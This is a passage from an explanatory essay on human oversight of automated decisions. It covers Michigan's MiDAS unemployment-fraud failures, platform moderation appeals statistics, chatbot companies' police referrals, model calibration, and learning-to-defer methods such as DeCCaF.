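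MiDAS searched for discrepancies between what employers and claimants had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and applied the agency's decision rules, known as logic trees, to the reply. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the software recorded intentional fraud. It also did so for certain answers, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The form didn't warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. The software had no way to establish intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

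The automated system usually produced its findings at night. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could take the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

One rule caused a large share of the errors. The software divided a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, so someone who earned well in January and lost their job in February still appeared to be working in March. Undark gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who reported earning $9,407.13 in 2015 before he was laid off in early February. The agency treated this as $723.62 a week for the whole quarter and accused him of working while claiming benefits.

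Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. According to Charette, fraud repayments and fines helped raise the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone.

High volume does not explain why Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency removed the investigators. Over 22 months the agency made about 67,700 findings of fraud. At an hour per case and six hours of casework a day, about 25 investigators could have examined them all. Suspicions that turned out to be unfounded would have added to the work, but the agency was cutting more than 400 jobs and could have kept some of those staff to do it. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 25 investigators would have cost about $4.6 million over the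 period. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### What the state's own review found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from the period and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

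| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. Many accounts, including Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), instead give the system's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an early review of about 22,000 of the automatic findings, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. If the final total includes those cases, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining automatic findings.

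The 85% and 44% figures do not measure how much the investigators helped. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received stronger cases. Both groups also contain only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so the table leaves out any case in which an investigator cleared the claimant.

Suppose that both groups began with the same mix, in which 850 of every 1,000 people suspected of fraud were innocent, and that investigators never cleared a real fraudster. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 730 of the 850 innocent people, or 86%. But the published figures would look the same if investigators had simply received better cases and cleared nobody, which would mean they contributed nothing.

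The investigators were also limited in what they could contribute. The US District Court noted that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software. Its opinion also casts doubt on how the agency classified cases. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but according to the records, the software changed the status of the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted cases like this as having staff involvement, the 44% partly reflects the software's own decisions.

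A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Some reversals also reflect a change in the rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals of findings that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

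The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "people halve the error rate". Even when an investigator was involved, more than four in ten findings were reversed on review, and most of the reversals in the interim report came from a rule that the investigators and the software both used.

### Errors that depend on context

Software can misread the material it has. Someone who writes "what a hero" under a video of a man kicking a dog means the opposite. A comment about monkeys is harmless under a zoo's photograph and racist abuse under a picture of a Black footballer. Language models handle many such cases better than older classifiers did, so the errors that software cannot detect vary by system.

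The software may also lack a fact that would decide the case. MiDAS could not read documents that staff had scanned into another of the agency's systems, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. One man faxed in his form, and the software found him guilty of fraud without access to it. A more intelligent program would have made the same mistake without the fax.

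Sometimes nobody has recorded the decisive fact. Carmelita Colvin, whose case Undark describes, claimed benefits after a cleaning company let her go. The company reported that she had quit, and MiDAS treated the report as true. When the employer testified in late 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An investigator could have asked the employer about this in 2014. In the agency's interim report, 15% of the reversals followed from new information that staff obtained by contacting the claimant.

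Software can also question people. MiDAS used a questionnaire, but it offered only a fixed set of answers, and the system treated people who did not reply as guilty. A program that could follow up an unclear answer, telephone the employer and leave the case open if it got no new information would make fewer of these errors.

Less common languages cause similar problems on social media. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears users' disputes with platforms under the Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers disputes that the Slovak association digiQ submitted about posts platforms had left up. Most of the posts contained hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. In digiQ's disputes where the centre could review the post, it disagreed with the platform 84% of the time. For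 disputes from a Polish group, mostly about posts in Polish, the figure was 64%.

These groups look for failures, so their results do not give the error rate for Slovak or Polish. Outsiders can't calculate it from the EU's database of moderation decisions either, because platforms do not have to record the language of a post. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of the database's entries from late 2023 and early 2024. Platforms applied 99% of the decisions uniformly across Europe. Manual decisions took longer than automated ones and more often applied only to particular countries. This may be because people handled the cases that depended on local law or language, though the database isn't enough to confirm it.

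An organisation can catch such errors without having a person review every item, but it needs reviewers who know the language or can obtain the missing fact, and some way to send them the right cases.

### One fault in thousands of decisions

Two ways of deciding can have the same average error rate but make very different numbers of errors on their worst days. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and 3% are wrong. If each decision goes wrong independently of the others, there will nearly always be between 250 and 350 errors a day. If instead a single fault makes every decision wrong on 3% of days, the average is still 300 errors a day, but on about 11 days a year all 10,000 decisions are wrong.

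Real systems fall between these extremes. Meta's bug in late 2025 more than doubled its wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long that period was or what kind of posts the bug affected. In the previous quarter it had wrongly removed about 570,000 items a day. If that number doubled for three days, the bug would have added 1.7 million wrongful removals but raised the quarter's total by only 3%. Meta could therefore truthfully report that its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent, and a reader who saw only quarterly averages would not notice the bug.

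Staff who re-read a few hundred removals every day would easily find a fault this widespread, because they would see the number of errors almost double. A sample is enough, but staff need to take one often, since a check at the end of the quarter would come too late for the people affected.

How much a second check adds also depends on how independent it is of the first. A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will miss nearly all the errors that the rule causes. Michigan's investigators did this whenever they averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter. Having several reviewers adds less independence if they share a rulebook, a training course or a screen that shows them the machine's answer.

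### Fresh judgements to measure against

An organisation can only measure how often its software is wrong by comparing the software's decisions with another judgement of the same items. Usually trained people provide that judgement by giving verdicts, called labels, on a sample. Old labels gradually stop being useful because language, products and tactics change.

On the hypothetical platform with a million items a day, the classifier catches 9,000 of 10,000 violations. Suppose users then adopt a new insult that the classifier doesn't recognise, and it catches only 6,000. The platform's records will show a third fewer violations, which looks like an improvement in users' behaviour. Only someone reading posts that the software passed would discover that the abuse is still there.

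The standards human reviewers apply can also change. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. The actual amount of nudity may not have changed. A company can distinguish a change in labelling from a change in content by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and the new instructions.

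Meta now also uses AI to help measure violations. This is reasonable if people regularly check the AI's labels, since software can label far more items than people can, which reduces sampling error. But if the model that grades the decisions has the same weaknesses as the model that makes them, the measured error rate will leave out the mistakes they share. For example, if neither model can detect irony, both will label an ironic threat harmless and no error will be recorded.

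### Where the rules themselves fail

Software can apply a rule perfectly and still produce a bad result. If MiDAS had divided every claimant's wages by 13 correctly, it would still have accused people of working in weeks when they were unemployed. Measuring how consistently the software follows the rule wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to look at a case and see that the outcome makes no sense.

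The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. An investigator free to question the rule might have wondered why an hourly or temporary worker's pay would never vary, or asked the employer for weekly figures, but one whose job was to follow the logic tree would have had no reason to do either.

Michigan's staff had doubts before the new system arrived. CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the result too punitive. The penalty was four times the overpayment, and managers could have taken that reluctance as a sign that the rule might be too harsh. State legislators reduced the fines in 2017. But reluctant staff can also let real fraud through. According to Carr, the state's auditor had earlier found that the agency might have overlooked millions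 of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

Judges who heard appeals noticed another problem early. In April 2014 one of them dismissed a finding against a landscaping worker who had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". That July another judge wrote that the software had been unable to read information in the file. The Detroit Free Press reported both decisions in an article that Government Technology carried. The agency kept making automatic findings for more than a year after the April decision.

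Reviewers can discover that a rule fails by reading a modest range of cases, but the discovery helps only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. Claimants who later sued alleged that officials took some judges off fraud cases after those judges raised concerns. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* summarises this allegation but does not establish whether it is true.

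### Someone to explain and answer for the decision

To explain a refusal, a person needs the evidence and reasons for it, but to answer for it, they must have had enough control to decide otherwise. In Michigan both were missing. The notices told people that they had misled the agency but not why it believed they had done so intentionally. Carr recounts that when claimants challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

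Undark found in 2020 that nobody involved in making or approving MiDAS had admitted responsibility in the court documents then available. The software company FAST said it had built what the agency asked for, and CSG said it had no power to set policy. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The state paid the 2024 settlement, so taxpayers bore the cost.

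A human signature on each decision would not necessarily have solved this, because human oversight can simply shift the blame to the reviewer, as it did in the Detroit facial recognition case. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a reviewer to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer takes the blame for the system's failures, even with little control over the system, and so protects the technology's reputation.

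One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also postponed repairs to a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

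The lender's clerk with 54 seconds for each recommendation is in much the same position. If a refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the clerk's name is on it, although someone else chose the software, the workload and the one-line explanation. The organisation can blame such a reviewer, who had too little time and information to help the applicant.

For minor decisions, a person who can explain and reverse them on request is probably enough. A user whose comment disappears can wait a day for an answer. But a finding of fraud accuses someone of dishonest intent and can cost them their wages before they learn of it, so a person should have to judge the evidence of intent before the penalty takes effect. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified. Whoever can change or stop the system should be responsible for it as a whole, since no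 individual reviewer can do either.

### The skill to take over

People also need to be able to decide cases when the software fails. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's examples, switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to an account Elish cites, the fatal error would have been easy to correct. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get little practice for such failures.

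The comparison between flying and office work is imperfect, because a benefits agency can usually hold new cases for a while when its software stops. But delay harms claimants, and recruiting and training investigators takes time. After Michigan's agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it took two years to finish reviewing the old ones.

The agency's workload grew enormously during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site that summarised a state audit, reports that from January 2020 to early December 2022 the agency closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review. But about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Trained staff can handle many cases, but requiring human review without enough people can leave claimants waiting for money they may be owed.

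Keeping a few experts in practice doesn't by itself provide that capacity. Ten reviewers who each read 360 items a day could handle 3,600 of the hypothetical platform's 28,800 daily flags. If the classifier failed, the platform would have to decide which flags they should read and what should happen to the rest. The experts could still recognise the failure, train others and judge the most serious cases. If the platform had dismissed all its experts, it could not quickly arrange for others to do this work.

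### Appeals as a substitute

Organisations that stop reviewing decisions usually point out that people can appeal. Relying on appeals is efficient in principle, because the person affected often knows the case best and has a reason to speak up. It also produces many corrections.

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, analysed the official filings of very large online platforms for the second half of 2025. Among the platforms that disclosed outcomes, users' complaints led to full or partial reversals in 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided cases, or 39.1%. The rate was still 35.5% without TikTok, the largest of them. The differences between platforms were much wider:

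| Platform | Complaints that led to a reversal |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

Google Search received 17.8 million complaints, but Google disclosed no outcomes. The companies reported all these figures themselves and may each define a complaint differently. Online shops may also reverse more decisions because sellers can send in a missing document. In those cases, the original removal could have been reasonable on the evidence available.

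A user who loses a complaint to a platform can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but few do. According to Maynard, users submitted 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided.

That figure probably exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong. When a platform doesn't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed material within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. In the year to March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, of which 72% were defaults. It examined the material in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Users won 88% of all decisions, including the defaults.

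The centre's *Transparency Report* shows that users can win by default without anyone reviewing the suspension. By March 2026 users had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts. More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but it had received the relevant material and reviewed the decision in fewer than 150. Platforms often said that they couldn't find the post that had triggered the suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could review. Almost all the other disputes it decided went to the user by default.

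The rulings are not binding either. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 disputes that the centre was able to review. The centre sided with them in 68%, but knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted on its decision. Decisions of all kinds took an average of 65 days, so even a platform that complied might remove a hateful post only after most of its audience had seen it.

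### Why people who appeal are not a random sample

To appeal, people have to know about the decision, understand it, meet the deadline and think it worth the effort. In Michigan, people resolved only 4,955 of the state's fraud findings (7%) through appeals. They left the other 62,784 unchallenged, and the agency later reversed 70% of those.

Many people did not learn of the accusation in time. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking and sent letters to addresses they had left. Brian Russell, an electrician, found out when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He repeatedly called the agency, when about 90% of calls went unanswered, and eventually learned that he had missed the deadline. A manager who assumed that people who didn't respond agreed with the decision would have concluded that the system was working well.

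Even where everyone receives a notice, those who appeal differ from those who don't. Someone who knows that they broke the rules has less reason to complain, which raises the reversal rate. Someone who lacks time, confidence or the right language may not complain despite being right, which lowers it. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, b the share of rightly treated people who appeal, and every appeal reaches the correct result, then:

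reversal rate = e × a ÷ [e × a + (1 − e) × b]

Two hypothetical platforms that each remove a million posts show how misleading the reversal rate can be.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 (5%) | 150,000 (15%) |
| Wrongly treated users who appeal | 20% | 2% |
| Rightly treated users who appeal | 1% | 1% |
| Appeals | 19,500 | 11,500 |
| Reversals | 10,000 | 3,000 |
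| Reversal rate | 51% | 26% |

Platform B makes three times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its reversal rate is half as high because its users seldom appeal. It could lower the rate further by hiding the appeal button from the users most likely to win their appeals.

Real platforms can discourage complaints too. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions in the half-year for clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed more than 1.5 million of them. Some limit is necessary because false complaints take time away from real ones, but the threat of suspension may also deter users with a good case. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are unusually accurate, that its users send many hopeless complaints, or that its reviews uphold too many wrong decisions.

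TikTok's figures illustrate how little can be learned from appeals about the decisions nobody contests. In its own report for the same half-year, the company counted about 259 million actions on its own initiative and decided 15.4 million complaints. If all the complaints concerned those actions, users contested about 6% of the actions, and TikTok reversed about 46% of those, or 2.8% of the total. The overall error rate would be about 2.8% if every uncontested decision was right, and 46% if uncontested decisions were wrong as often as contested ones. The true rate is probably much nearer 2.8%, but the appeals alone can't establish it.

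Appeals are an even weaker check on what software does not act on. Someone whose post is deleted has a personal reason to object, but a violation that stays up may have no obvious victim, or its victims may never see it. Organised groups fill part of this gap at Appeals Centre Europe. In March 2026 one group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a single football match, and the centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. Such campaigns can expose a serious failure, but they find violations only in the content that groups choose to examine.

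## Which cases are hard, and how software finds them

When an organisation relies on appeals, the people who complain determine which cases get reviewed. If it wants reviewers to see the right cases, it has to choose them itself. The usual advice is to let software handle the easy cases and give people the hard ones, but a case can be hard in four senses, and a method that finds one kind can miss the others.

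### Four senses of "hard case"

An item is uncertain if the sorting system can't determine which answer is right. It is contested if competent people who know the same facts disagree about it. It is high-stakes if a wrong decision would do serious harm, and unfamiliar if it is unlike the examples used to train the system. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

| Item | Uncertain | Contested | Costly | Unfamiliar |
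|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred photograph of a kitchen knife, which may be a banned weapon | Yes | No | No | No |
| A crude joke about a politician, of a kind moderators often remove | No | Yes | No | No |
| A detailed plan to kill a named person | No | No | Yes | No |
| An advertisement for fake watches disguised as a chess puzzle | No | No | No | Yes |

Anyone who opens the full listing can see that the knife is for cooking, and the seller loses a few minutes if it is wrongly removed. Any panel of moderators might disagree about the joke, but software trained on thousands of past removals can be 97% confident about it, because it predicts what moderators usually do. The software mistakes the disguised advertisement for an ordinary chess puzzle and passes it with high confidence, although a person would spot it at once.

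Organisations need different information to find each kind of hard case. The model's score shows how uncertain its decision is. To find contested items, several people have to judge the same item independently. Somebody has to estimate in advance how serious a mistake would be for each type of decision. Engineers can measure how much an item differs from the training examples, but only on the features they choose to compare.

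Careful people with written criteria disagree more than one might expect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reports how well two of its authors agreed when they separately decided which research papers belonged in their review. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.43 for titles and abstracts. If each author kept about a fifth of the papers, they agreed on 82% of them, compared with 68% expected by chance. Kappa fell to 0.28 for full texts, even though the authors had more to read, probably because the first round had already removed the obvious cases.

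### A conversation that may call for the police

When a chatbot user writes about hurting someone, the company that runs the chatbot may have to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company divides this decision between software and trained staff. The software scans users' content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked or known material. The staff then read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, act on a violation or pass it on for more detailed review.

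Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time. By this account, software never reports anyone on its own, but no person reviews the conversations it doesn't flag.

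The final stage is small. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Even if each took 40 hours to investigate, about 20 investigators could have handled them. Investigations that ended without a referral would add to the work, but OpenAI has not said how many there were. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company also did not say how many conversations the referrals came from, or how many arrests or charges followed. The total therefore doesn't show how accurate the decisions were.

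Some of these cases are hard only because a mistake would be serious. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), citing the Palm Beach Post, describes a financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and how. Software flagged the conversations, staff reviewed them and OpenAI reported them to the FBI. The county sheriff's detectives compared the conversations with text messages he had sent her and arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years' probation. There was little doubt about what he had written, but staff still had good reason to read it before OpenAI reported it.

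Rijo recounts a Brazilian case in which context was in dispute. Police arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Police jailed an innocent man if the lawyer is right, but ignoring the messages might have led to the boy's death if the accusation is true. Anthropic also makes such reports. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that a woman in Florida faces a felony charge over violent ideas she described to the company's chatbot, Claude.

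Other conversations are hard because people disagree about how to handle them. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes dissent among OpenAI employees over violent conversations and the company's failures to report them. Two people can agree on what a user wrote and how likely the user is to act, yet disagree about how much danger justifies a report, so a better model of the user's intentions would not settle their disagreement.

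OpenAI says it focuses especially on "hard cases", such as inputs that may or may not be legitimate, sophisticated attempts to evade its safeguards, and repeated misuse. Inputs of the first kind are uncertain and new methods of evasion are unfamiliar, but a user who keeps breaking the same rule may be easy to recognise. The list does not include explicit threats, where a mistake may do the most harm, but the review process covers them by escalating cases according to their potential harm.

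The company divides the work similarly for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a classifier that scores images it hasn't seen before, and the scores guide human reviewers. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). This made a flagged image about twice as likely to be abusive (100/52 ≈ 1.9). Roughly halving the number of flagged images that staff must open is a large benefit, but the result doesn't show how many abusive images the classifier missed.

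### From a score to a decision

The simplest way to route items uses only the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the answer it rates most likely. If a model gives one post a 97% chance of breaking a rule and another a 3% chance, it is 97% confident in removing the first and keeping the second. With a threshold of 95%, the software decides both posts itself and sends any post with lower confidence to a human reviewer.

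This works as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 10,000 decisions. A manager who trusted that figure would expect about 500 errors, but if the model is right only 85% of the time, there will be about 1,500.

To check calibration, staff label a sample of items, group them by the model's stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share the model got right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps:

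expected calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share right − stated confidence|

Here n is the number of items in a group, N is the number in the whole sample, and Σ means adding up over the groups. If 8,000 items are in groups with a gap of one percentage point and 2,000 are in groups with a gap of ten, the average is 2.8 points. The average looks small even though the model's confidence scores are badly off for a fifth of the items.

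Like an average error rate, overall calibration can hide failures in one language. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every decision, and sorts 95% of English posts correctly but only 60% of Slovak ones. If six in seven posts are English and the rest are Slovak, the model is perfectly calibrated on average, but it will still decide far too many Slovak posts without human review.

The scores also have to separate the decisions that are probably right from those that may be wrong, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. If 1% of posts break a rule, a model that gives every post a 1% chance of breaking it is calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which posts to review.

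The organisation has to choose between automating more decisions and making fewer mistakes in the decisions it automates. Researchers call the share of items that software decides alone its "coverage". Suppose a model sorts 10,000 items and reviewers would make mistakes on 10% of the items in every group.

| Model's confidence | Items | Model's mistakes | Reviewers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |
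| 95% to 99% | 2,000 | 60 | 200 |
| 80% to 95% | 1,800 | 216 | 180 |
| Below 80% | 1,200 | 420 | 120 |

Different thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate in automatic decisions | Mistakes by software and reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (software decides all) | 100% | 7.2% | 721 |
| 80% | 88% | 3.4% | 421 |
| 95% | 70% | 1.2% | 385 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 525 |
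| People decide all | 0% | – | 1,000 |

A higher threshold always lowers the error rate in the automatic decisions. But above 95% the total number of mistakes rises, because people start to decide items that the software handles better than they do. An organisation that reported only the error rate of its automatic decisions would choose the 99% threshold and make 140 more mistakes than it needed to.

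The value of each additional review also falls quickly. The first 1,200 reviews prevent 300 mistakes, or one for every four reviews. Lowering coverage from 88% to 70% adds 1,800 reviews but prevents only 36 more mistakes, or one for every fifty reviews.

The example assumes that reviewers do equally well on every group, which is unlikely. The software's confidence indicates where it is likely to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. A photograph may be too blurred for the reviewer as well as the software. If reviewers, like the software, were wrong about 35% of the items in the lowest group, deferring those items would not reduce errors.

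### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a way of training software to take the person's accuracy into account. Since the 1950s, researchers had studied classifiers that decline to answer, but these declined based only on their own confidence. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Madras and colleagues criticised this approach in 2018 and proposed training the classifier and the deferral rule together, with human error counted in the result.

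The training aims to minimise a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the whole arrangement performs. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give its simplest form:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}]

In this formula, x is the item, y the right answer, h(x) the software's answer and m the person's. The rule r(x) is 0 if the software decides and 1 if it defers to the person. Each expression in curly brackets is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E means the average over all items. The loss is therefore the share of items that end with a wrong answer. The software's mistakes on deferred items don't count, nor do mistakes the person would have made on items they never saw.

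The best possible rule defers an item to a person if the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the software's. If the software is 70% likely to be right, it should defer to a reviewer who is 90% likely to be right but not to one who is 60% likely. A reviewer may also know something missing from the software's input, such as what a local slang word means, and can then be more accurate than even the best possible classifier using that input.

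A computer can't minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly as the software improves. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute. A common one adds "defer" as a third answer beside "remove" and "keep". Training rewards the model for raising the score of the right answer, and also for raising the score of "defer" on items that the person judged correctly.

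A classifier trained together with its deferral rule may specialise in the items it keeps and become worse at those it usually defers. If the reviewers are ill or on holiday, the software has to decide the items it is least suited to handle. Alves and colleagues train the two parts separately for this reason.

A more basic problem is that the loss requires a right answer for every item. In fraud detection, the right answer often becomes known later. For a contested joke, y may be only the majority vote of several labellers, so the loss treats anyone who disagrees as mistaken. Software trained on such votes could learn not to defer to the one reviewer who understands a minority dialect.

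### Sending reviewers where they prevent most harm

The loss also treats all mistakes alike. If they differ in cost, an organisation short of reviewers should rank items by the harm that a review would prevent:

harm prevented = (machine's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a mistake

Suppose the software has a 45% chance of being wrong about a forum comment, the reviewer has a 30% chance, and a mistake does 1 unit of harm. Review prevents 0.15 units of harm on average. For a decision to freeze a family's benefits, the software has a 3% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 1%, but a mistake does 100 units of harm. Review then prevents 2 units on average, about 13 times as much. Software that refers cases to the reviewer only when its confidence falls below a threshold would refer the comment and decide the benefits case alone.

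The ranking should also account for how long each review takes. If the comment takes one minute and the benefits file takes ten, a minute spent on the file still prevents more harm, 0.2 units against 0.15. If the file takes 20 minutes, the comment ranks higher. If the reviewer is more likely than the software to be wrong about an item, reviewing it would be expected to add harm, so the item should stay with the software however serious it is.

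When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the organisation has to weigh each separately. Suppose software estimates a 10% chance that a conversation contains a real plan for violence. Missing a real plan does 1,000 units of harm, and wrongly reporting someone does 50. The expected harm is 100 units if the conversation is ignored (10% of 1,000) and 45 if the user is reported (90% of 50). Reporting is therefore the less harmful choice, although the user is probably not planning violence. A reviewer who would judge both real plans and harmless conversations correctly 95% of the time reduces the expected harm to about 7 units, about 38 fewer than reporting without review.

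But if a wrongful report counts as 200 units of harm, automatic reporting has an expected harm of 180, and ignoring the conversation becomes the better automatic choice. Whoever sets these values largely decides what the software will do. The harm is also easy to underestimate. Huxiu points out that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which could hide people who need help and would not show up in any single case file.

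The rule is least reliable where it seems most useful. In the benefits example, it depends on whether the software's true error rate is 3% or 1%, and at 1% the review prevents nothing. Someone who checked 100 decisions would expect to find three mistakes at the higher rate and one at the lower, but chance could easily produce either number at either rate.

### Limits on cost and staff

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed DeCCaF, which applies similar reasoning to a team of analysts. A classifier estimates the chance that each application is fraudulent. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. An assignment program then distributes the whole batch to make correct decisions as likely as possible. It limits each analyst's caseload because it might otherwise send everything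 to the best analyst.

Earlier methods often needed every analyst's opinion on every training case. DeCCaF needs only one opinion per case, which is what a fraud department's records normally contain. Its training gives more weight to more serious mistakes. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer counts 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 wrongful rejections.

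The researchers tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate program first raised alerts, then nine simulated analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of them. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. The table gives the cost of mistakes per 100 alerts in the main cost setting, counting each missed fraud as 1.

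| Who decides the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, cases assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

With fewer alerts, DeCCaF cut the classifier's costs by 1.18, but about half of that saving came from having analysts at all, since random assignment saved 0.58. With more alerts, having analysts accounted for a larger share. The reported cost reduction averaged 8.4% across the six scenarios. DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method in five of them. In the sixth, where alerts were few and wrongful rejections had the lowest cost, it did no better than random assignment, and its model of the analysts could not predict which of their decisions were likely to be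 right.

The simulated analysts made mistakes according to a formula that used details of each application and, in some cases, the alert program's score. Their accuracy stayed the same however many cases they had handled. Real analysts may err in less predictable ways, which would make them harder to model.

Assigning cases by difficulty can also distort analysts' records. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their error rate may become the highest in the team. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and the system can learn how their judgement changes.

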